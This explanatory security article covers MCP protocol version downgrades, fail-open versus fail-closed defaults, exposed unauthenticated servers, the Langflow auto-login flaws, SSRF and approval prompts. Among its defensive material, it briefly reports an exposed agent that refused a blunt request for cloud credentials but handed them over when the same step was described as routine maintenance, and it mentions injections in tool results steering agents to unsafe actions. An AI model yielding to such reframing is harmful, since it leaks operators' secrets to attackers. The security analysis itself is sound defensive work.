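
Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each confirmation. The record identifies the action, the event in which the user confirmed it, and the number b of times it may happen. Every later request for the same action under the same confirmation leads back to this record, whatever token it carries. CapLease reserves one use before the call and reuses the same idempotency key on every retry, so that

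effects ≤ calls admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

If the user wants a second $80 refund, a new confirmation creates a new record. In tests on the 4,036 repeated calls, CapLease allowed no duplicate effects. An ordinary server database with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored record, not the token's design. The first inequality also holds only if the service that carries out the action honours the key.

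The hard part is recognising equivalent calls, because two calls may describe the same refund with different arguments. CapLease therefore needs rules for each tool. These rules reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same in the test.

CapLease also depends on correct labels for tools that have effects. When the researchers wrongly marked such tools as read-only, 97% of their security test cases led to an unsafe action. A host that uses this protection therefore can't rely on the read-only hints that MCP servers supply.

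## Version negotiation and downgrade

Several of the protections described so far exist only in the July 2026 revision of MCP. For example, servers that follow an older revision don't have to compare a request's headers with its body. A call gets the newer protections only if the client and server choose that revision, and they choose before any of those protections apply.

If C is the set of versions that the client supports and S the set that the server supports, the newest version available to both is

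v = max(C ∩ S).

Using any version older than v is a downgrade. Cautious software settings and outdated records can cause one even without an attacker.

### How TLS protects the choice of version

TLS 1.3 authenticates the whole handshake, so the connection fails if an attacker deletes the newest version from the client's list. The IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), which replaced the 2018 text of the standard, defines the goal as both sides ending up with the same settings they would have chosen without an attack.

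If they end up with TLS 1.2, the older version's weaker rules apply to the rest of the handshake, so TLS 1.3 adds a second safeguard. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to use TLS 1.2 must end its 32-byte random value with these eight bytes:

44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01

When a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates TLS 1.2, it ends its random value with eight fixed bytes, the first seven of which spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. A client that supports TLS 1.3 checks for this mark and breaks off the connection if it finds it, because both sides could have used TLS 1.3. A server that supports only TLS 1.2 sends ordinary random bytes there, which practically never match. An attacker can't erase the mark unnoticed, because the server signs the random values during the TLS 1.2 handshake. The mark gives no protection with static RSA, an old key exchange method that lacks this signature.

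Some faulty servers drop the connection when they receive a version they don't recognise. A client could retry with an older version, but the IETF advises against this because it allows downgrade attacks. In 2014 the POODLE attack exploited browsers that retried in this way. An attacker who made the first attempts fail could get the browser to use SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996. If early data caused the failure, the TLS 1.3 standard does allow the client to retry without it, but the client should keep TLS 1.3 switched on.

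### What MCP inherits from the connection

Over HTTPS, MCP's version information travels inside the TLS connection, so a network adversary can't change it. The TLS handshake itself protects only the choice of TLS version, because it ends before the client sends its first MCP message and doesn't depend on the MCP version.

A gateway that terminates the TLS connection can rewrite the MCP version information as easily as any other text. The server's operator can offer whatever versions they like. The stdio transport doesn't use TLS.

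MCP itself has no equivalent of TLS's authenticated handshake or downgrade mark. Modern versions have no handshake to authenticate, since the server accepts or rejects each request separately. If a client opens a legacy connection to a server that supports both legacy and modern versions, the server answers, and nothing alerts the client that a newer version was available.

### How the client and server agree on a version

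Every modern request includes its protocol version. If the server doesn't support that version, it must return an `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError`, code -32022, with a list of the versions it does support. In Model Context Protocol's example, a client asks for the imaginary version 1900-01-01, and the server replies that it supports 2026-07-28 and 2025-11-25. The client should then retry with a version both support, or show the user an error if there is none. The client doesn't have to choose the newest shared version, but this has little effect while there is only one modern version.

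A client can also ask which versions a server supports in advance by sending `server/discover`. Servers must support this request, but clients don't have to use it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply lists the server's versions and capabilities and usually includes its self-reported name. It can also contain `instructions`, free text that tells a language model how to use the server. This text can reach the model before the client has fetched any tool descriptions. Because the model reads it, a client that pins tool descriptions has the same reason to pin the instructions.

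Legacy servers don't know either mechanism, so a client that supports both generations has to work out which kind of server it has reached. Over HTTP, it can do so as follows:

1. The client sends an ordinary modern request.
2. If the server returns a result, the client continues with the modern version.
3. If the server returns status 400, the client reads the body of the reply. If it finds an error that modern servers use, such as an unsupported version or a header mismatch, it corrects the request or picks another version and tries again.
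4. If the body is empty or contains anything else, the client starts the legacy `initialize` handshake.

The third step prevents an accidental downgrade. Modern servers return status 400 for several errors that the client can fix, so a client that checked only the status code would abandon the modern version unnecessarily.

Stdio has no HTTP status codes, so the client should send `server/discover` first. A normal reply or a recognised modern error shows the server is modern, and the client must not fall back to the handshake. Any other error, or no reply, means the server is legacy. The client can't rely on one particular error code, because legacy servers return different errors to a request they don't expect, and some return nothing.

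Under both procedures, an answer that the client doesn't recognise leads to the older version. Model Context Protocol summarises the possible combinations, which come to this:

| | Modern server | Server that supports both | Legacy server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern client | Modern | Modern | Fails |
| Client that supports both | Modern | Modern | Legacy, after the fallback |
| Legacy client | Fails | Legacy | Legacy |

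Some legacy servers never check that a handshake has taken place, so they run a modern client's `tools/call` under the old rules instead of rejecting it. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that even clients that support only modern versions send `server/discover` first over stdio, so that the connection to a legacy server fails before any tool runs.

Legacy clients cannot move up to a newer version. A modern-only server should list the protocol versions it supports in the error it returns to them, because that message may be the only explanation the user sees.

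### What a legacy connection lacks

A client that falls back gives up several protections:

- **Header validation.** Legacy revisions don't require the server to check that the headers match the body, so a gateway can't rely on the headers.
- **The ban on server-initiated requests.** A legacy server can send its own requests to the client, including prompts for the host's model. On a modern connection, the official TypeScript development kit discards such requests without answering, according to Model Context Protocol.
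- **Requests that stand alone.** A legacy server can tie requests together with a session identifier, which someone else may steal.
- **Notifications by subscription.** A modern client receives only the kinds of change notifications it asked for. Legacy servers send them unprompted.

In the TypeScript kit, the OAuth protections (the issuer check and the separation of credentials) work with both generations once a developer has enabled them.

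Some developers choose a legacy connection for its features. The Python kit's documentation recommends one for applications that rely on server-initiated requests, such as a server asking the user a question during a call. These applications use the older version even when the server supports the newer one.

### The TypeScript kit's policy

The TypeScript kit has three modes, which Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* sets out in detail:

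| Mode | How the client connects | If the server supports only legacy versions |
|---|---|---|
| `legacy` (the default) | Uses the old handshake and never asks about newer versions | Connects |
| `auto` | Sends `server/discover` and uses whichever generation it finds | Falls back and connects |
| `pin` | Sends `server/discover` and accepts only the chosen modern version | Refuses to connect |

By default, upgrading the kit doesn't change which protocol an application uses. An application built with the newest kit keeps using the 2025 protocol with a server that supports both generations until its developer changes one setting. It can't connect to a modern-only server. This default protects existing applications from unexpected changes, but it also causes downgrades even when there is no attacker.

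In `auto` mode, the client has to interpret every possible response to its first request, the probe:

| What happens to the probe | What the client does | Result | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server returns status 401 or 403 | Reports an authorization failure | Fails closed | The access check answers before the MCP software receives the probe |
| The server returns a 5xx status | Reports a server failure | Fails closed | A broken server gives no evidence of its version |
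| The server reports success but sends no usable reply | Refuses to connect | Fails closed | An unusable reply gives no evidence either |
| No answer over HTTP | Reports a timeout | Fails closed | Silence means that the server is down |
| No answer over stdio | Starts the legacy handshake | Fails open | Some legacy servers never answer an unknown request before the handshake |
| The local server exits | Starts the legacy handshake | Fails open | Servers built with the official Rust kit do this when a request precedes the handshake |
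| A browser reports a cross-origin error | Starts the legacy handshake | Fails open | Many legacy servers have lists of permitted headers that predate the new ones |
| The server returns another error that isn't a modern one | Starts the legacy handshake | Fails open | Legacy servers don't recognise the probe |

If a server answers the probe with a 401, the client completes the sign-in and then sends the probe again. MCP's sign-in process starts with a 401, so a client that took that status as a sign of an old server would downgrade its first connection to many protected modern servers. The maintainers apply the rule that "auth status never selects an era" even to a gateway that answers the probe with 403 but would let the old handshake through.

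Over HTTP, these choices avoid the mistake behind POODLE. A network adversary can block a probe but can't forge a reply inside a working TLS connection, and a blocked probe causes an error instead of a fallback to an older version. Stdio is more permissive, but the client is connecting to a program on the same computer, with no network in between.

Under the browser exception, the kit falls back with less evidence than in the other cases, because it has not seen the server's answer. Browsers stop a web page from reading another site's replies unless that site permits it, and they hide the details of the refusal from the page.

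A developer who wants automatic detection without these exceptions can list only modern versions as supported, which removes the fallback. Over stdio, the kit starts a second, short-lived copy of the server for the detection probe, and if a legacy server never replies, the user waits for the full timeout. The documentation therefore advises against making `auto` the default in command-line tools that start a server for each command.

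### Other official kits

The Python and Ruby kits detect the version automatically unless the developer chooses otherwise. The same server can therefore have a modern connection with a Python client and a legacy one with a TypeScript client, even if both clients use the latest official software with default settings.

Pinning a version also works differently in Python and TypeScript. A pinned TypeScript client first confirms the version with the server, while a pinned Python client sends no probe and assumes that the server supports it. The Python documentation describes this as the developer's promise: "The client doesn't check" (Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* for Python). The pinned Python client never starts the old handshake, but some legacy servers process modern calls under the old rules, so a successful call doesn't prove that the server performs the modern checks.

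### Servers that accept both generations

Companies often can't upgrade every client at once, because different teams control them. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore expects many servers to support both generations for a time.

On such a server, the client determines which protocol revision applies. If a request contains the modern version information, the server follows the July revision. If the client opens with `initialize`, the server follows a legacy revision for the rest of that session or, over stdio, for as long as the process runs. The server can handle both kinds of client at the same address at once. The Ruby kit's servers support both without configuration, according to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery*.

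The TypeScript kit's standard HTTP handler also accepts both older and modern clients by default, and a developer can set `legacy: 'reject'` to refuse older ones. Companies that run an old server beside a new one can use a helper function to sort requests. It sends only requests that aren't labeled as modern to the old server. A request with a malformed label goes to the modern server, which rejects it, so a client can't reach the old server by sending a broken modern request.

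Inside Java, a site run by Oracle's Java team, describes a server that scores the urgency of patients' complaints. The developers added a modern path in front of the existing one. A request takes the modern path only if its version header is exactly `2026-07-28`, and the server then compares the method in the header with the one in the body. All other requests, including those without a version header, take the old path. Both paths use the same scoring code, but each has its own tests. The team can upgrade without disconnecting any clients, but the new header checks apply only to clients that declare the new version.

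### Missing version headers and gateways

MCP introduced the version header in the June 2025 revision, so older clients don't send it. A server that still supports such clients may treat a request without the header as version 2025-03-26. All other servers must reject the request.

Amazon's AgentCore Gateway is permissive about missing version headers, according to HKU SPACE's *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec*. If the header is missing, the gateway assumes 2025-03-26, one of the oldest versions of the protocol. It rejects requests that declare an unsupported version.

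The specification's advice to gateways is stricter. A gateway that makes decisions based on the copied headers should check the version and reject the request if the version is older or missing. Körbächer urges companies to add this check immediately and gives a sample rule that allows a request only if

`request.headers["mcp-protocol-version"] == "2026-07-28"`.

The rule fails closed, since a missing header doesn't equal the required value. It would also block the revision planned for March 2027 until someone updates the rule, which is inconvenient but safe. Companies that must accept older clients can send them through a slower path that reads each request's body.

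Gateways and monitoring tools also shouldn't count a connection as modern because of one modern-looking request. A client in `auto` mode includes modern version information in its probe even if it then falls back to an older version.

### Extensions that only one side supports

Clients and servers can also agree on optional extensions, such as one for long-running tasks. Each side lists its extensions among its capabilities. If only one side supports an extension, that side must fall back to the core protocol or reject the request with an error.

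Falling back to the core protocol is sensible for a feature such as an interactive display, because the user still gets the result as text. It would be a poor choice for an extension that protects messages, because they would then be sent unprotected. MCP leaves the decision to each extension's designers and recommends that they document what happens. For a security extension, they should choose rejection.

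### Remembering the version or signing it

MCP recommends that clients remember a server's protocol generation for as long as a local process runs or, over HTTP, for each web address. Clients may also keep this record across restarts. The record is mainly meant to avoid repeated probes, but a client can also use it as a pin to guard against later downgrades.

Model Context Protocol's *Gateways and worker fleets* explains that, in the TypeScript kit, if the record lists a server as modern and the server no longer is, the first request fails and someone notices. If the record lists a server as legacy but the operator has since upgraded it, the connection still works and nothing corrects the record. The maintainers therefore advise hosts to date each legacy record and discard it after a fixed time, 24 hours in their example.

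A client's record that a server is modern protects the client only if the host handles a failure correctly. MCP lets the client probe again when the record turns out to be wrong, and in `auto` mode the second probe can end in a legacy connection. To prevent downgrades, the host should then stop or warn the user, much as AttestMCP warns when a server's expected credentials are missing.

Remembering a server's version doesn't protect the client on first contact. If a badly configured gateway makes a modern server look old the first time, the client records the wrong version. The server could close this gap by signing its list of versions together with the client's request, so that a gateway couldn't remove an entry without invalidating the signature. The MCPS draft does something similar, but only in the handshake that modern versions have dropped.

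| | Remembered version | Signed negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway changes the version list on first contact | Not detected | Detected |
| A gateway changes it on a later contact | Detected, if the host doesn't fall back | Detected |
| The server's operator deliberately offers only an old version | Detected only if the server used to be modern | Not detected |
| What the client needs | A stored record | The server's key, and a reason to expect a signature |

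The last row shows a limit of signing. A gateway could remove the signature along with the list entry, and the client would notice only if it already knew, from a setting or an earlier connection, that this server signs its replies. Signing therefore doesn't entirely remove the need for the client to store information about the server.

A fixed minimum version is simpler for an organisation that knows which servers it uses. A client with a TypeScript pin has no fallback that the gateway, the server's operator or anyone else could trigger, but it can't connect to servers that haven't upgraded.

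### Adoption of the July revision

Support for the new revision arrived quickly. The official Python, TypeScript, Go and C# SDKs had beta versions before the release, and the Ruby SDK has since added full support, according to Model Context Protocol's *3 posts tagged sdk* (2026). GitHub (2026) announced on 23 July, five days before the release, that its MCP server already supported the revision. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and tool vendors followed within days. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a gradual introduction across the company's Claude products.

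These announcements show which software can use the revision, but not how many connections use it. Download figures don't show this either, because the TypeScript kit makes legacy connections by default.

### How long the old versions will last

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) normally requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Its *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* allows as little as ninety days if the feature poses an active security risk, shown by a published security advisory or documented attacks, and the problem cannot be fixed while keeping the feature.

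The July revision deprecated several features, including sampling, protocol-level logging and Dynamic Client Registration. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove them in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, which rules out the revision planned for March 2027.

The handshake and protocol-level sessions aren't on this list. The July revision deleted them without deprecating them first, as the API company Zuplo points out. A modern-only server can refuse legacy clients today, and Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* (2026) warns companies not to read the twelve-month period as a promise that old and new software will work together for a year.

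*Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) doesn't force anyone to stop using legacy versions. It treats the lifecycle of a feature separately from that of a revision, and development kits may keep supporting a feature after its removal. TLS is stricter. Its current standard forbids TLS 1.0 and 1.1, and *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) excludes even TLS 1.2 from new protocols.

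MCP has set no date after which clients must stop falling back, so each organisation has to choose its own. Körbächer advises platform teams to run both generations side by side for a limited period and set a shutdown date for the older endpoints.

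## What happens by default when a check is missing or fails

When a security check doesn't clearly pass, the developer's default usually determines whether the software serves or refuses the request. A company makes a similar choice when it shuts down its legacy endpoints and refuses requests it could still have served.

When a stranger calls a calendar server, the server may have no login, the caller's token may have expired, or the token may look valid while the service that could confirm it is down. The caller has proved nothing in any of these cases, but only the expired token gives the server a reason to refuse. In the other two, the server has no evidence either way, so it will let the caller in if it is programmed to refuse only on evidence against the caller.

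### What the specification requires

In technical standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks one that a developer may ignore for a good reason. MCP uses both words for the checks in this table:

| Check | Nobody configured it | It ran and failed | It could not be run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Allowed, though servers SHOULD authenticate all connections | The server MUST reject the request | The server MUST reject a token it can't confirm was meant for it |
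| `Origin` header, which names the website behind a browser's request | Not allowed, since servers MUST validate it | The server MUST return status 403 | No stated response if the header is absent |
| Approval by a person | A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a call | The person stops the call | No stated response if nobody answers |
| Validation of tool results | Clients SHOULD validate them | No stated response | No stated response |

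Other rules explicitly require clients to stop if an authorization server doesn't advertise PKCE, and modern servers to reject requests whose required headers are missing or don't match the body. The host's developer has to decide what happens when an approval or result check is missing or fails.

Common software behaves inconsistently when a check can't run. For example, the version probe in the official TypeScript SDK stops after a server error but falls back to the old protocol if a local server doesn't respond. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a course for security testers, lists authentication that fails open as a separate type of flaw. It also notes that an MCP server accepts requests from any program that can send them, not just AI assistants.

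### Servers that ask for no credentials

Authorization is optional in MCP because some servers, such as a public weather server, have no secrets to protect, and a login would only keep people out. But an operator can also put a payroll database on the internet without a login, and this violates at most a recommendation (a "SHOULD") in the specification, not a requirement.

Three security companies have looked for open servers. Knostic's *Exposing the Unseen*, by Goldberg, describes a search that used custom scripts and Shodan, an index of devices on the internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports on a scan of the public internet in April 2026. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* starts with the cloud environments in the company's own data, and 80% of those environments contain MCP.

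| | Goldberg | Censys | Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed servers | 1,862 | 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses | At least one in about a sixth of the environments with MCP |
| What the researchers tried | Listing the tools of 119 servers | Listing tools and data, without running anything | Listing tools and calling some of them |
| Result | All 119 listed their tools without authentication | 11,379 services offered at least one tool | About 70% listed all their tools, and about 42% returned real data |

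Censys had counted more than 21,000 servers by 6 May, but it started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase may come from finding servers that already existed.

A well-built server can show its tools to everyone and still reject anonymous calls, as some of those Wiz tested did. An open tool list therefore doesn't prove that a server is insecure, so the 42% figure is more informative than the 70%, although it includes servers that are public on purpose. About 10% of exposed servers gave access to a sensitive system, and one returned a named person's retirement balance without a login. Wiz didn't call tools that could change or delete records, so it can't confirm that those calls would have worked.

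Censys found 1,056 services that offered direct database queries and roughly 90 with tools that, judging by their names, run commands. Some may be decoys. One server seemed to publish a company's API keys, but Censys concluded that it was probably a trap for attackers or a test with invented data.

The surveys differ on protocol versions. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still negotiate the original 2024-11-05 version, while Censys found 2025-03-26 on 89.4%. The difference may come from the versions the scanners proposed, because in the legacy handshake the client proposes a version and a server that supports several normally accepts it. Neither figure, then, reliably shows the newest version a server supports.

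Operators may not notice when someone abuses an open server. Many of these servers store a credential for the database behind them and use it for every caller. The database receives a well-formed request with a valid credential and answers it. No login fails, so nothing triggers an alert. Wiz recommends requiring authentication for tool calls even where the tool list is public, and limiting what the stored credential can do.

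Some exposed servers offer a language-model agent with command-line access as a tool, so blocking a harmful request depends on the model refusing it. One such agent refused a blunt request for cloud credentials but returned them when researchers described the same step as routine maintenance. This makes refusal a weaker check than token expiry, which no one can get around by rewording a request.

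### Why a local address proves little

A server that accepts connections only from the user's own computer can still be unsafe without a login, because the user's web browser also runs on that computer and runs code from every site the user visits.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading another site's replies. They identify a site by its scheme, domain name and port. A domain's owner can change the network address it leads to at any time. In DNS rebinding, a page loads from the attacker's domain, and the attacker then points that domain at 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. The browser still treats it as the same site, so the page can send requests to a server running on the user's computer and read the replies.

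The `Origin` check stops this. The browser sets the header to the site the page came from, and the page's code can't change it. The header still contains the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only known origins returns a 403. Model Context Protocol also recommends that local servers bind to localhost, so that they accept connections only from the same machine. This blocks other computers but not the user's own browser, so a local web server needs both protections. Servers that use stdio avoid the problem because they don't listen for network connections.

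The specification calls for a 403 response only when the `Origin` header is "present and invalid". Ordinary MCP clients aren't web pages and usually don't send the header, so a server that required it would lock out most of its users. A program outside the browser can omit the header or set it to any value, so the check is a good defence against hostile web pages but can't replace a login.

MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing servers during development, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-49596. The Inspector consists of a page in the developer's browser and a local proxy that starts the server under test. The proxy didn't authenticate requests, so a hostile website could reach it through the developer's browser and have it run commands on the developer's computer. The attacker needed no further flaw because the proxy was designed to start programs. Version 0.14.1 fixed this by requiring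 a secret session token and checking each request's origin. The NSA cites the case as an old weakness that returned because developers of AI tools had neglected basic security.

Attackers could bypass a "localhost-only" restriction in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, and create MCP server configurations, according to AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory*. Version 1.11.0 fixed the flaw. Such restrictions are generally fragile because a proxy on the same machine can make a remote request look local.

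Trusting a company network has the same weakness on a larger scale, because one compromised laptop or poorly secured server gives an attacker an address inside it. The NSA advises organisations to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers that need no login, including any that staff installed without approval.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow can also offer the workflows that people build in it as MCP tools. By default, it used to log every visitor in as a superuser, an account with full control, without asking for a password. This is convenient for one person trying the program on a laptop, but anyone who moved Langflow to a public server without changing the setting gave visitors full control. The setting's description in the source code warned that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments".

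The repairs took several attempts in 2026:

- On 2 July, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed that the login service gave a superuser token to anyone who could reach it over the network. The token lasted 365 days. Loose browser settings could also let other websites steal it. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) gives version 1.10.1 as the fix.
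- On 5 August came a flaw in projects whose owners had set up OAuth. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-8446* (2026) records that callers could bypass authentication there too, so the owners had configured a check that didn't protect them.
- On 21 August, IBM disclosed that Langflow could treat anonymous MCP callers as the superuser if a project kept its default authentication setting, "none". An earlier fix had left that setting off the list of those that require a key, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization*. Version 1.11.2 corrected this.
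- On 28 October, IBM disclosed four more flaws, two of them critical and usable without an account. The company described one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", as The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports. Only version 1.13.0 fixes them.

Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that the earlier fixes shortened the token's lifetime but still issued tokens to anonymous callers. Turning off automatic login didn't always help either, because in Langflow 1.10.1 and earlier the default superuser account could still accept its publicly known password, according to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, an advisory from the security company Horizon3.ai.

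Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, removes the cause by turning automatic login off by default. In *Langflow*, Cornelißen (2026) advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to assume that all keys stored on it were stolen and to replace them, since upgrading doesn't invalidate stolen keys.

Langflow's worst design decision was to treat callers it couldn't identify as the superuser, so each gap in its checks gave them full access. If it had treated them as guests with no rights, a missing check would have caused little harm.

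In August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a Langflow flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. The flaw combined automatic login with a feature for running users' code. By 30 October the list contained six Langflow flaws, but neither of the two critical ones from IBM's latest bulletin.

### Servers that fetched internal addresses

Many MCP tools fetch the contents of a web address they are given. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker uses such a tool to make the server contact an internal system that the attacker can't reach directly. The internal system may respond without requiring credentials because the request comes from inside the network. Wiz confirmed this flaw in a small share of the exposed servers it tested and obtained temporary cloud credentials from them.

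By October 2026, five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported in their MCP servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, describes the cases:

- Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases didn't check the network address it was about to contact and placed no limits on redirects. The repair added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a defence against DNS rebinding.
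- JPMorgan Chase had a documentation server with two tools that fetched pages. One checked the domain against a list of permitted ones, while the other fetched any address. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers.
- Weaviate, a database company, restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own hosts.
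- France's digital directorate, DINUM, fixed its server for the national open-data platform, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang fixed a server of its own.

Google's defence against DNS rebinding is necessary because a domain can resolve to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later. The server has to check the address it actually connects to, and check again after every redirect.

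In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because that also depends on how many servers Mohiuddin examined without finding it. Mohiuddin also reported that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings.

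The MCP specification has binding rules on origins, tokens and headers, but it leaves each developer to decide which addresses a tool may safely fetch. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) therefore goes too far in contending that the specification defines no binding security requirements.

As at JPMorgan, the protection in Langflow was not used everywhere. Langflow had a function for blocking internal addresses, but several components sent requests without calling it. One component skipped the check even when the operator had switched it on, according to IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by server-side request forgery*. An operator reading the settings page would believe the check was running. Sending all outgoing requests through one function or filtering proxy is safer than relying on every component to call the check.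 The NSA recommends such a proxy, with a list of permitted destinations.

### Approval prompts

None of these checks can show whether the user wanted a particular call, so hosts ask the user. The NSA distinguishes between consent to use an account, such as the user's GitHub account, and permission to take a particular action. Hosts usually ask for consent once but may ask for permission many times a day.

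Hosts skip asking the user for approval a second time in several situations. The user may have chosen "Always Allow", as many did with Claude Desktop, or the server may have marked the tool as read-only. The tool may have gained new capabilities since the user approved it, and the NSA notes that users are often not told about such changes. The agent may also be running at night with nobody there to ask.

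The last situation is a check that can't run because the user doesn't answer the approval prompt. A host that treats silence as consent has in effect turned approval off, so an unanswered prompt should count as a refusal when it times out. The agent can save its work and ask again later. For routine lookups, the user can approve a named tool in advance for a limited time, since that is still the user's decision.

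Asking users for approval more often doesn't necessarily make them safer. Suppose a user is asked to approve 100 calls a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful call about once every 100 days. As models get better at resisting prompt injection, harmful calls become rarer, and the user has even less reason to expect one.

Browser warnings provide evidence of how people treat such interruptions. In a 2013 field study of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 33% of Firefox's. Most users of both browsers heeded malware warnings, so a warning's design and subject probably matter. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, which may be why so many people dismissed them. The percentages don't carry over to agents, because the study is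 more than a decade old and agents' approval prompts are also part of ordinary work.

The available figures for agents, such as Ameur and colleagues' figures for tool updates, mostly count the questions people are asked and don't measure how carefully people answer them. Maloyan and Namiot's results for user approval also assume that people read what they approve.

Hosts should ask for confirmation only before actions that could cause significant loss or are hard to reverse. The prompt should show the recipient and contents in full, which the confirmation box in the WhatsApp demonstration did not do.

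### Gateways and scanners that give no answer

Many companies check calls automatically instead. A gateway queries a policy service to determine whether to allow a call, and a content scanner checks the result for hostile instructions. Either check can time out. A scanner can also return an uncertain score, such as a 40% chance that a web page contains an injection. MCP doesn't define content scanners, so it has no rule for these cases. The NSA calls MCP-aware security proxies limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

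When a check fails, the right response depends on whether the tool has already run. If the service that checks policy fails before a refund is issued, the gateway can refuse the call and no refund goes out. If the scanner that checks results fails afterwards, blocking the result won't reverse the refund, and the agent, unable to see the outcome, may try to issue it again. The gateway should therefore withhold the unscanned result but tell the agent that the tool ran and that it shouldn't repeat the call. The gateway must generate this message itself, because any text copied from the result would also be unscanned.

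Blocking every doubtful result can make an agent useless for long tasks. If a scanner wrongly blocks a share f of harmless results, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task with n calls meets no false block is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If each call has a 1% chance of failure, about 39% of tasks with 50 calls will meet at least one failure. A policy service that fails to answer one request in a thousand would interrupt about 5% of such tasks. These figures are illustrative, but a failure rate that a person browsing the web would hardly notice can be a serious problem for an agent that makes many calls.

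When a score is uncertain, a host can also let the model read the page but remove the tools that send messages or open private files until the task ends. The model can still answer a question about the weather, but an injection in the page can't make it use those tools. This only works if software outside the model removes them, since a misled model might ignore an instruction not to use them.

### When refusing costs less

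Suppose a check can't run, and the call is harmful with probability p. Let H be the cost of a harmful call and R the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Carrying on costs pH on average, and refusing costs (1 − p)R. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

p > R / (R + H).

If a refusal wastes $5 of someone's time and a harmful payment costs $10,000, the gateway should refuse whenever more than about one call in 2,000 is harmful. If a weather lookup can do only a few dollars' worth of damage, by the same calculation the gateway should usually let it through.

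Estimating p is difficult because attackers can cause the failure themselves, so the share of harmful calls on an ordinary day is not a reliable guide. The NSA warns that attackers can exhaust servers with malformed inputs or with tasks that are legitimate but overly complex. If a gateway allows calls whenever its scanner is overloaded, an attacker has a reason to overload it. Calls that arrive during an outage may then be much more dangerous than usual, which favours refusing any call with serious consequences.

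Refusals also have drawbacks that R doesn't include. If a check stops people's work often enough, they will look for a way around it, and one user who switches it off permanently may lose more protection than a few exceptions would have removed. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the reason for each refusal, offering an approved way to continue, and making any exception expire.

Langflow changed its login default late, which put existing users at risk of losing access. Its release notes list required sign-in as a breaking change. Owners who had relied on automatic login needed to set up a password before upgrading to version 1.13.0, or they could lock themselves out. The Hacker News adds that deleting and reinstalling the program to regain access can permanently destroy the owner's workflows. Requiring a login from a program's first release avoids this problem.
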